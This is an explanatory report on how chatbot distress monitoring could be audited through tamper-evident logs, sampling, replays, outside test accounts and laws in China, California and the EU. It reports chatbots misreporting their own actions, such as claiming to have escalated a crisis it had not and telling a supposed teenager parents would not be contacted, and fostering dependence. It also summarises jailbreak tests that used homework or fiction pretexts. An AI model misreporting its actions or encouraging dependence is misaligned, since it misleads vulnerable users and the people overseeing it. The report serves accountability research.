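| Hash | What the software hashes to make it |
|---|---|
| a to f | Records d0 to d5, one each, in order |
| g | a and b together |
| h | c and d together |
| i | e and f together |
| j | Record d6, which has no partner |
| k | g and h together |
| l | i and j together |
| Root | k and l together |

To prove that d3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor that record and three hashes: c, g and l. The auditor then rebuilds the path to the root:

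1. Hash d3 to get d.
2. Hash c and d together to get h.
3. Hash g and h together to get k.
4. Hash k and l together, and compare the result with the lodged root.

The auditor does not read the other six records. For a log of 1,000,000 conversations, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with their tree for a log of 80 million events. A proof from the hash chain might take 800 MB, while the tree needed 3 KB.

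A similar proof shows that no earlier record has been changed or removed as a log has grown. If the log above had four records yesterday, its root was k. An auditor who kept k needs only one more hash, l, to confirm that today's seven-record log contains the same four records.

The hashes can leak some information. In the example, c is the hash of another user's record. If that record contained only a score and the words "no action", the auditor could hash every likely version until one matched c. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

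### Conversations that never reached the log

These methods protect records only once they are in the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an event does so honestly and that a separate party stores it, but a chatbot company both submits and stores its own events. It could leave out an embarrassing conversation or record an action it never took, and the hashes would preserve the false version.

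When a certificate log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't supply that proof, the timestamp is evidence of the omission.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design for chatbots, in which the user and the company both sign a root that covers every conversation in the account. The user's devices compare roots to detect a server that gives them different histories. The design treats edited prompts and regenerated replies as branches, so ordinary editing doesn't look like tampering. In a prototype, the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

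Xing and colleagues cite the Raine lawsuit as a case in which authenticating the chats depends on traditional evidence, such as seized devices or trust in the company's logs. The receipts they propose would help authenticate what the user and the chatbot wrote. Internal scores and actions would need separate receipts, because the user never sees them and so can't vouch for them.

Without receipts, an auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with independent counts. Turn numbers might jump from 60 to 62, or the company might have logged 500 alerts when its text-message provider billed it for 430. In a research trial, the number of people assigned to the chatbot provides such a count. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits a chatbot for guided reflection against its system prompt. The researchers had transcripts for 185 of the 222 people randomly assigned to the chatbot. Some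 of the other 37 may never have opened it, but the researchers knew how many transcripts could be missing.

### No misses in 3,000 conversations

The auditor can check the company's positive predictive value of 80% (1,600 of 2,000) by having clinicians reread the flagged conversations. Sensitivity is harder to check because any missed crises are among the 998,000 conversations that the classifier didn't flag.

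Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 of these at random, and trained readers find no crisis in any of them. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations were crises, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

The chance of drawing no misses falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the share of missed crises. By the rule of three, the bound is roughly 3/*n* after *n* random draws with no misses.

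A rate of 0.1% would mean about 998 missed crises, so the classifier would have caught 1,600 of 2,598, a sensitivity of 62%. The company could truthfully announce that independent experts had found no missed crisis in 3,000 conversations, even though its classifier might have missed nearly four in ten crises.

| Sensitivity to demonstrate | Most misses allowed | Unflagged conversations to read without finding a miss |
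|---|---|---|
| 62% | 998 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 400 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 178 | 16,800 |
| 95% | 84 | 35,600 |

Reading 16,800 conversations at five minutes each would take 1,400 hours. Even a good classifier, with a true sensitivity of 95%, would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing the test, because a single miss in those conversations would fail it. To give such a classifier a fair chance of passing, the auditor would have to read more conversations and allow a few misses.

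The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every crisis. If they overlook one in five, the bound on missed crises rises to 0.125% and the lowest plausible sensitivity falls to 56%.

If the company stores scores for unflagged conversations, the auditor can sample where misses are most likely. Suppose the classifier missed 500 crises, and 400 of them are among 20,000 conversations that scored between 0.40 and 0.80. A random sample of 3,000 from all unflagged conversations would contain one or two misses on average, and none 22% of the time. A sample of 3,000 from the 0.40–0.80 band would contain about 60. The auditor also needs the random sample, because the band leaves out crises with very low scores. The last photograph Adam Raine uploaded, for example, reportedly scored 0%.

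The hashes make the sampling harder to rig. The company lodges the Merkle root first, the auditor then chooses positions at random, and the company has to supply those conversations with their proofs. If the company knew the choices before lodging the root, it could alter those records.

### Running old conversations again

The auditor can check that the stated classifier produced the logged scores by running stored conversations through an archived copy and comparing the results. The copy has to be the exact version the company used, with the same instructions. If the company kept only the classifier's successor, a different score may just mean that the new classifier works differently.

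Changed thresholds cause a similar problem. A conversation that scored 0.75 would have been flagged if the threshold that day was 0.70, but not if it was 0.80. The auditor needs the threshold in force when each score was assigned.

Random variation makes logged scores hard to verify, even with a perfect copy of the classifier. Rao and colleagues note that AI systems can behave differently when given the same input. A classifier built on a language model might score a conversation 0.62 once and 0.66 the next time. The auditor could replay the conversation 20 times and check whether the logged score falls within the range of the new scores. Near the threshold, the same conversation may be flagged in one run and not in another, so small differences in the number of flags don't prove misconduct.

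An auditor can regenerate single replies from the stored history, but not a whole conversation, because once a new reply differs from the original, the user's next message may no longer fit. Replies obtained through a developer's interface (API) also may not represent what users saw. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) provides evidence of this problem from outputs collected from live chatbots.

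If the replay runs on the company's server, the company could also cheat by returning a score for text other than what the auditor sent. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this kind of fraud with 1,500 small classifiers. They trained auditing models to tell a classifier's real response from its response to a different input. Access to the classifier's internal calculations was decisive, and its earliest layers helped most. Real distress classifiers may be much larger, so the result might not apply to them. Auditors could avoid the problem by running the archived classifier on their own hardware, after checking that its hash matches one the company lodged when it began using that version.

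### Deleted text and surviving hashes

If the log uses a Merkle tree, the company can delete a chat at a user's request by erasing the text and keeping only its hash. The tree's root doesn't change, so an auditor can still confirm that a record existed at that position and that the others are intact. If the company also erases the random number that was hashed with the text, nobody without a copy of it can test guesses about what the user wrote. A user who saved both the text and the number can still prove that their copy is genuine.

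Xing and colleagues handle deletion by replacing the conversation's root with one that marks it as deleted, while preserving evidence of its earlier state. Crosby and Wallach developed a way to delete many records under an agreed rule and prove that nobody deleted anything else. They attach a summary to each point in the tree. In a chatbot's log, the summary could be the highest distress score below that point. An auditor could then confirm that a deleted group contained no high scores.

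An auditor still needs the text to replay or reread conversations. Under retention periods like Anthropic's, an auditor who arrived after a year could reread most of the flagged conversations but none of the unflagged ones that users had deleted. If users had deleted 10% of the imagined company's unflagged conversations, the 0.1% bound wouldn't apply to those 99,800. People may be especially likely to delete chats about a crisis, and a crisis rate of 1% among the deleted conversations would add 998 misses. The auditor could reduce this gap by sampling conversations every week, before the text is deleted.

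### Did the action help?

An entry such as "helpline shown" proves at most that the software displayed a helpline number. An auditor would first check what wrote the entry, because in the Brooks case the chatbot claimed to have escalated the conversation when it had not. The entry can't show whether the action helped, which depends on how the user fared afterward and how they would have fared without it.

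Researchers can use stored scores to test whether an intervention helps, provided the company keeps scores below the threshold as well as above it. If the threshold is 0.80, users who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only those at 0.81 receive the intervention. If the users at 0.81 do better over the following month, the intervention is a likely reason. To learn how users fared, researchers would have to contact them or get their consent to consult health records. The result would apply only to people near the threshold.

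### How much access auditors get

Goyal and colleagues examined how far auditors can make up for limited access to a model with more data or computing power. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, data and computing power mattered more than access. For detecting lies told by four large language models, seeing one internal layer mattered most, while more data and computing power helped modestly. A company that refuses to open its model might therefore offer more data instead, but this works only for some tasks. By the same logic, access to a distress classifier's internals wouldn't replace reading thousands of unflagged conversations. The researchers suggest that others could study access to logs in the same way, but they didn't do so.

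They also describe the restrictions on a recent outside inquiry. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The inquiry wasn't about chatbot users, but an auditor under the same restrictions could not read 16,800 conversations or investigate an unexpected gap in a log.

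*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The lowest matches the best current practice, so an auditor today would have to take some of the imagined company's claims on trust.

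Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If the company raised its threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 the day after the audit, the estimate of missed crises would no longer apply. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

Privacy is another obstacle. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that companies' promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. A Merkle proof limits how many chats an auditor sees, but someone still has to read a conversation to decide whether the classifier missed a crisis.

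### A dispute that logs could settle

No independent audit of a company's crisis monitoring based on the company's own logs appears to be public. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* used a similar method, with access to all 17,930 logged turns, but it audited a chatbot's behaviour in a trial, not a company's crisis monitoring.

The dispute over Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents is about how long the accounts had been linked. OpenAI put the minimum at three hours, according to IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Engadget reported that OpenAI said a technical issue may also have delayed alerts.

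OpenAI could resolve this by releasing, for each test account, the times of linking, the message, the score, any flag, the staff review and the alert. If an account had been linked for long enough but the score was below the threshold, the classifier missed the case. A flag without a review would point to a problem with staffing or routing, and an approved alert that never arrived would point to a delivery fault. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute that ran the tests, hopes OpenAI will share company data with outside researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

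Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of the cases that called for a crisis response before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and in 23% afterward. OpenAI says its aggregated data show that under-18 users saw more hotline resources during the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both could be right if OpenAI counted total hotline appearances, because that total can rise while the share of crisis conversations that include one falls. To calculate that share, OpenAI would need to know how many conversations called for a hotline, including those its classifiers missed.

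## Testing from outside, without the company's logs

Until OpenAI releases records like these, outsiders have to work without them. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows people, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Researchers can still pose as users, compare versions of a service, or ask people to share their chats.

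### Posing as teenagers

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of prompts, classifiers and settings that the company switches on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI promised reminders to take breaks and added eating disorders to its alerts to parents, which already covered suicide, self-harm and violence. It also said ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

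In October, Common Sense Media's testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, so the testers knew whether each response should include one, which a company's logs don't show.

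After the launch, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource in 74% of the 201 cases, down from 77%. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Making the model more cautious on every topic would improve its replies about depression but add to the needless referrals.

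The teen settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

### No alerts on new accounts

To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and two older girls with eating disorders. Each script set out a backstory, opening messages and how the disclosures would deepen. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

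The testers did receive four alerts on two accounts that they used for weeks of other crisis prompts. Before the launch, they sent 990 prompts from one account and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from the other account and received two more, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Those two alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more came as the crisis conversations continued.

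The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of any one conversation. If so, OpenAI is using something like the running count described in the Raine case, which can miss a teenager's first disclosure. But the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, and the testers had sent them far more prompts, so history may not be the reason.

OpenAI's objection that newly linked accounts can't yet produce alerts applies to only some of these accounts, because others had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required. OpenAI added that requirement to a help page after reviewing a draft of the institute's findings.

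The institute could narrow this dispute without OpenAI's logs by publishing how long it had linked each account. If 13 accounts had been linked long enough to produce alerts and none did, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate would be about 21%. If only five had, it would be 45%. The accounts shared four scripts, so they weren't fully independent trials, but either rate would be poor for a feature that parents rely on in a crisis. If OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links accounts because a child is already in trouble gets no alerts for the first three hours.

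Common Sense Media has a stake in the result. According to the Los Angeles Times, it tested ChatGPT against the requirements of a California law that it sponsored, and its institute gets some of its funding from industry.

Testers also saw ChatGPT tell a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental alerts were switched on for that account. As in the Brooks case, the chatbot's statements about what happens to a conversation are unreliable.

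### Two warnings from four accounts

Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning in a separate test. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran the test from 13 to 16 October. Its researchers set up one parent account and one teen account in each of the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland, registered each teenager as 13, and waited at least a day after linking them. They then used every teen account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

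The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after testing ended.

Press reports describe the parental warnings differently. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un "adolescente"* mentions four linked accounts and says that parents did not reliably receive warnings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which draws on the group's release, says ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The group may have been counting conversations. The whole test produced only three alerts, two of them to the Irish parent.

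Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Two failures in four trials give an estimate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 93%. With 50 failures in 100 trials, the interval would narrow to between about 40% and 60%. To show with the same confidence that alerts fail less than 5% of the time, testers would need to try 59 accounts and get an alert from every one.

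The test does show that the alert can fail. The accounts had been linked for well over three hours, so OpenAI's objection to the other test doesn't apply. The same questions had also triggered alerts in two other countries, which suggests they were serious enough to warrant one. Without OpenAI's logs, nobody can tell at which stage the North American alerts were lost.

The result also complicates the theory about account history, because the British and Irish accounts were new that month and parents still received alerts within minutes. Alerts may work differently by country, since the Youth AI Safety Institute ran all its tests from the US, but a two-two split could easily be chance.

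The researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often claiming that the request was for homework or fiction, and raised the total to 98 (82%). OpenAI rightly objected that the method doesn't reflect typical use. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer, although the higher one is relevant to a teenager who keeps asking.

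### Friendly talk and break reminders

The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested whether ChatGPT discouraged emotional dependence. Testers sent 168 prompts about relationships, growing up and similar topics from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch. Most answers were functionally identical in both rounds. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night and added a note about the importance of sleep.

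ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play when a prompt asked for it openly. Excessive friendliness is harder to ban because, like flattery, it is a matter of degree.

Before the launch, nearly every ChatGPT reply to a serious crisis prompt contained a question, but afterward only 13% did. This gives a teenager less reason to keep chatting, but many of the earlier questions were safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. ChatGPT still ended many crisis replies with an offer to keep talking.

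Break reminders appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. The software seems to measure the length of one chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for every topic could chat all evening without seeing a reminder. A timer that covers all chats on an account would fix this.

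Testers found a similar gap in age detection. They wrote as young teenagers on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 but never switched the account to the teen version, so the account's protections didn't change.

### ChatGPT's app and its developer interface

A company can add safeguards to its consumer app that its developer interface (API) lacks. Comparing the two should show how much those safeguards help, if the same model runs behind both. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made this comparison for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but tested only the app for Meta AI. They ran 420 multi-turn attacks in English and French to try to elicit six kinds of harmful content covered by Canada's proposed Bill C-34.

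The attacks succeeded 62% of the time through ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time in its app. If each system faced 60 attacks, as the totals imply, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the app was running different models:

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | No result |
| Mostly GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 | No result | 38% |

The comparison changes both the safeguards and the model. If attacks on the app's models also succeeded 38% of the time through the API, the app's safeguards would be adding nothing. If they succeeded 76% of the time, the safeguards would be stopping half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. OpenAI could, if it logs which model produced each reply and whether a filter blocked it.

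Attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded only 5% of the time. This result was easier to interpret because the researchers could see a classifier blocking requests before the model answered. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 67% of the time through the app and 62% through the API, so the app was no safer.

These attacks test whether a system refuses harmful requests, but a system that passes may still fail to detect a user in distress.

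### Conversations that users hand over

Scripts can't reproduce weeks of a real person's conversations with a chatbot. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, to find out how each responds when users are vulnerable. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a chatbot's behaviour.

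The researchers had a language model sort every user message into one of five categories, such as distress about outside events, internal distress or a strongly held belief. It sorted the replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. They then estimated how often each kind of reply led to each kind of next message. Finally, an algorithm found the rewards that best fitted the chatbot's choices and used them to calculate its response policy, which is the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message. These rewards summarise the chatbot's behaviour and do not show how the company trained it.

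When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika tended to ask questions and express warmth. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users create their own characters. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, GPT-4.1 also increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. A test that covered only first conversations would miss these changes.

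The labelling model found 80% of follow-up questions but only about a third of the replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user to outside help, so the true rate of those replies could be around three times the measured one.

The choice of transcripts is a bigger problem. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated 553 conversations, and the researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and role-play unrelated to the user's real life. Donors may hold back their most embarrassing chats, or they may donate because something went wrong, so it is unclear whether the sample makes the apps look better or worse than they are. People who died or cut themselves off are unlikely to be in the sample.

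The GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a controlled study in which 110 participants chatted weekly with a version of the model that had few standing instructions. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Replika therefore also means comparing study participants with volunteer donors, and Chu and colleagues caution against attributing the differences to the platforms alone. The four-week trend is more convincing because it follows one group of people, though weekly chats would have produced 440 transcripts rather than 386, and the people who skipped sessions may have differed from the rest.

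### What outsiders can learn, and what only the logs contain

| Method | What it adds to a company's logs | What only the logs can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Whether a warning reaches a parent after a known, scripted crisis | Where a missing alert got lost, and how many real users trigger alerts |
| App against API | How rival companies' systems handle the same attacks | Which model wrote each reply, and which filter stepped in |
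| Donated transcripts | How depressed, lonely or attached users were, from questionnaires | How the chatbot responded to everyone who didn't donate |

An auditor could combine test accounts with logs. Testers would run several hundred scripted crises on ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the company which ones, and the auditor would later look up the score, review and alert for each crisis. This would estimate sensitivity directly, without searching thousands of unflagged conversations for rare misses. The estimate would apply only to crises like the scripted ones, and real teenagers may be less explicit than testers.

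## What laws require companies to detect, log and report

An auditor can look up a distress score only if the company kept it and has to disclose it, and the laws that now apply to chatbots don't guarantee either. Several require a company to respond when a user is in crisis, but very few require records that would show how many crises it missed.

| Law | Who it covers | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
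| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system in the EU | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Companies that supply such models in the EU | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots available in California | Since 1 January 2026, with annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Services that offer the public in mainland China sustained emotional interaction | Since 15 July 2026 |
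| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Operators of companion chatbots with young users | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties on high-risk systems | Providers of such systems and organisations that use them | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

### China: distress, dependence and a call to the family

China's rules go furthest in requiring companies to monitor users' feelings. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and the law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants, education and research are not covered unless they involve such interaction, so a homework helper that consoles a student every night might be covered. According to Latham & Watkins'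 *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules are unlikely to apply to companies operating from abroad.

Article 13 requires two levels of response to distress. If a provider finds that a user is having extreme emotional swings, it must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, the provider must step in with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. This might cover the person in Anthropic's rating scale who wanted to invest their life savings by the phases of the moon.

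OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is optional, whereas Article 12 requires Chinese providers to make users give their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact. A mistaken alert can therefore reach the family of someone who never opted in. Article 13 requires the danger to be clear, but it sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a person to review the case before an alert goes out.

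Article 18 requires a milder response to dependence. A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction must show a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder requires only a timer, but detecting dependence usually requires a history across many sessions, and the rules don't define the term or specify how much history to use. An unnecessary pop-up does little harm, but pop-ups may not help much either, because many people who are attached to a chatbot already know it is a machine.

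The rules also ban some kinds of influence. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessive catering to users, inducing emotional dependency, undermining real relationships, and using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions. City-Yuwa's translation links the first three more tightly, so a breach seems to require catering that induces dependence and damages relationships, and flattery alone would be legal.

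Article 10 requires companies to monitor safety and keep network logs as other laws provide. China's Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep these logs for at least six months. The logs record how a network operates and what security events occur, but they need not contain the text of a chat or a distress score.

Providers must also assess their own safety before launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how they identify and handle users in extreme states, as well as users' ages and time spent on the service. Providers submit the report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews such reports every year and can inspect providers that did not carry out the assessment properly. These articles do not require providers to estimate how many users in crisis they missed, or to publish the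 assessment's results.

Where other laws set no penalty, the highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that harm someone's life or health. The power to shut down a service is a much greater threat to a large company. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing user-created agents before the rules took effect, and *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (Xinhua, 2026) adds Yuanbao. Removing a feature may be easier than monitoring it, but some of its users will presumably look for companionship elsewhere.

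### California: one number a year

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, covers fewer signals. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video game characters and voice assistants.

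It is unclear whether ChatGPT qualifies. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and ChatGPT can remember users and talk to them about their feelings. It would be hard to argue that people use it only for productivity.

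Under SB 243, an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service when they express such thoughts, so the operator needs some way to detect them, even when the user has broken no rule. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and, at least every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* notes, however, that the law provides no method for telling minors from adults.

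Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period* confirms that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and that annual reporting starts on 1 July 2027. Operators will then send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts and for stopping the chatbot from responding with talk of suicide. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be counting referrals.

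The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a monitor works. Suppose two companies each had 1,000 conversations with users in crisis.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis conversations with a referral | 900 | 300 |
| Crisis conversations without one | 100 | 700 |
| Referrals to people not in crisis | 0 | 600 |
| Referrals reported to the state | 900 | 900 |

The reports would be identical even though B missed seven times as many crises. The count also doesn't measure how many people received referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 referrals. If each counted as a notification, they would all be added to the total, and readers couldn't tell that they went to one boy whose condition was getting worse.

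An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful figures. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. It also required regular audits by an independent third party. The enacted law requires neither the two counts nor the audits. Detection counts would have left out the cases a classifier missed, but an auditor could have looked for those.

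The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the annual report may contain only the three listed items. An operator that had tested its classifier properly therefore couldn't include the error rates in the report. It could publish them separately but has no duty to.

SB 243 doesn't set a retention period for chats or scores, and it doesn't require operators to measure dependence or flattery. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. As in the Raine case, a lawsuit may reveal chats that no annual report contains, provided the company still has them.

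### Telling parents

In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Newsom promised to work on another bill, and in September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

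Press accounts disagree about what triggers a warning to parents. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that operators must notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* gives the trigger as signs of emotional distress, which would cover far more children. CalMatters' *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) mentions mandatory reporting of threats of suicide and self-harm, along with time limits, timely crisis support and restrictions on targeted advertising.

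The law, which OpenAI publicly supported, also requires operators to assess risks. It would take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's default rule, although individual duties can start later. A warning to a parent leaves a record outside the company, unlike the referrals that operators count under SB 243. Families could compare the alerts they received with the chats on a child's account, as the testers who posed as teenagers did.

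### Why a general chatbot falls outside the EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act has the most demanding record-keeping duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. The Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not general conversation or companionship. AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as some medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

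| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically, including events that help to identify risks |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system monitor it, warn the provider of risks and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime |
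| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents within 15 days in most cases, or within 10 if someone has died |

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of these duties were due to begin. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A chatbot whose maker sells it as a treatment for depression could qualify as a medical device and have to meet these duties in 2028. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would also have to meet them, but its logs would cover hiring. Neither rule protects someone who confides in the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

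Even for a high-risk system, providers report an incident only after harm has occurred, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. A rising number of distress flags does not qualify. Article 72 is better suited to early warning because it requires providers to collect data before anything has gone wrong. Its usefulness will depend on whether a provider's monitoring plan covers user distress or only whether the product works as advertised.

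The monitor itself could be high-risk in some cases. The Act lists emotion recognition as a sensitive use but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. This definition excludes classifiers that analyze only typed messages but probably includes those that infer distress from a person's voice. A company using such a voice classifier could therefore have to keep more thorough logs for the classifier than for its chatbot.

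### Duties on the model behind the chatbot

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers must document how they built their models. Providers whose models carry systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, and track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the models behind the most widely used chatbots very probably exceed. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

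A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to report a death connected with a model within 10 days and serious harm to health, explicitly including mental health, within 15. They also agreed to keep related documents for at least five years. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a report on a case like Allan Brooks's, but it applies only if the company learns of the harm and suspects that its model contributed. Brooks emailed OpenAI's support team about the harm and the chatbot's part in it, and received advice on managing the chatbot's memory.

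The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That would cover an election campaign run with a persuasive chatbot, but it wouldn't easily cover a lonely user's growing dependence, even if a million people were in the same position, because nobody is pursuing a strategy against them.

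### A ban that needs a comparison

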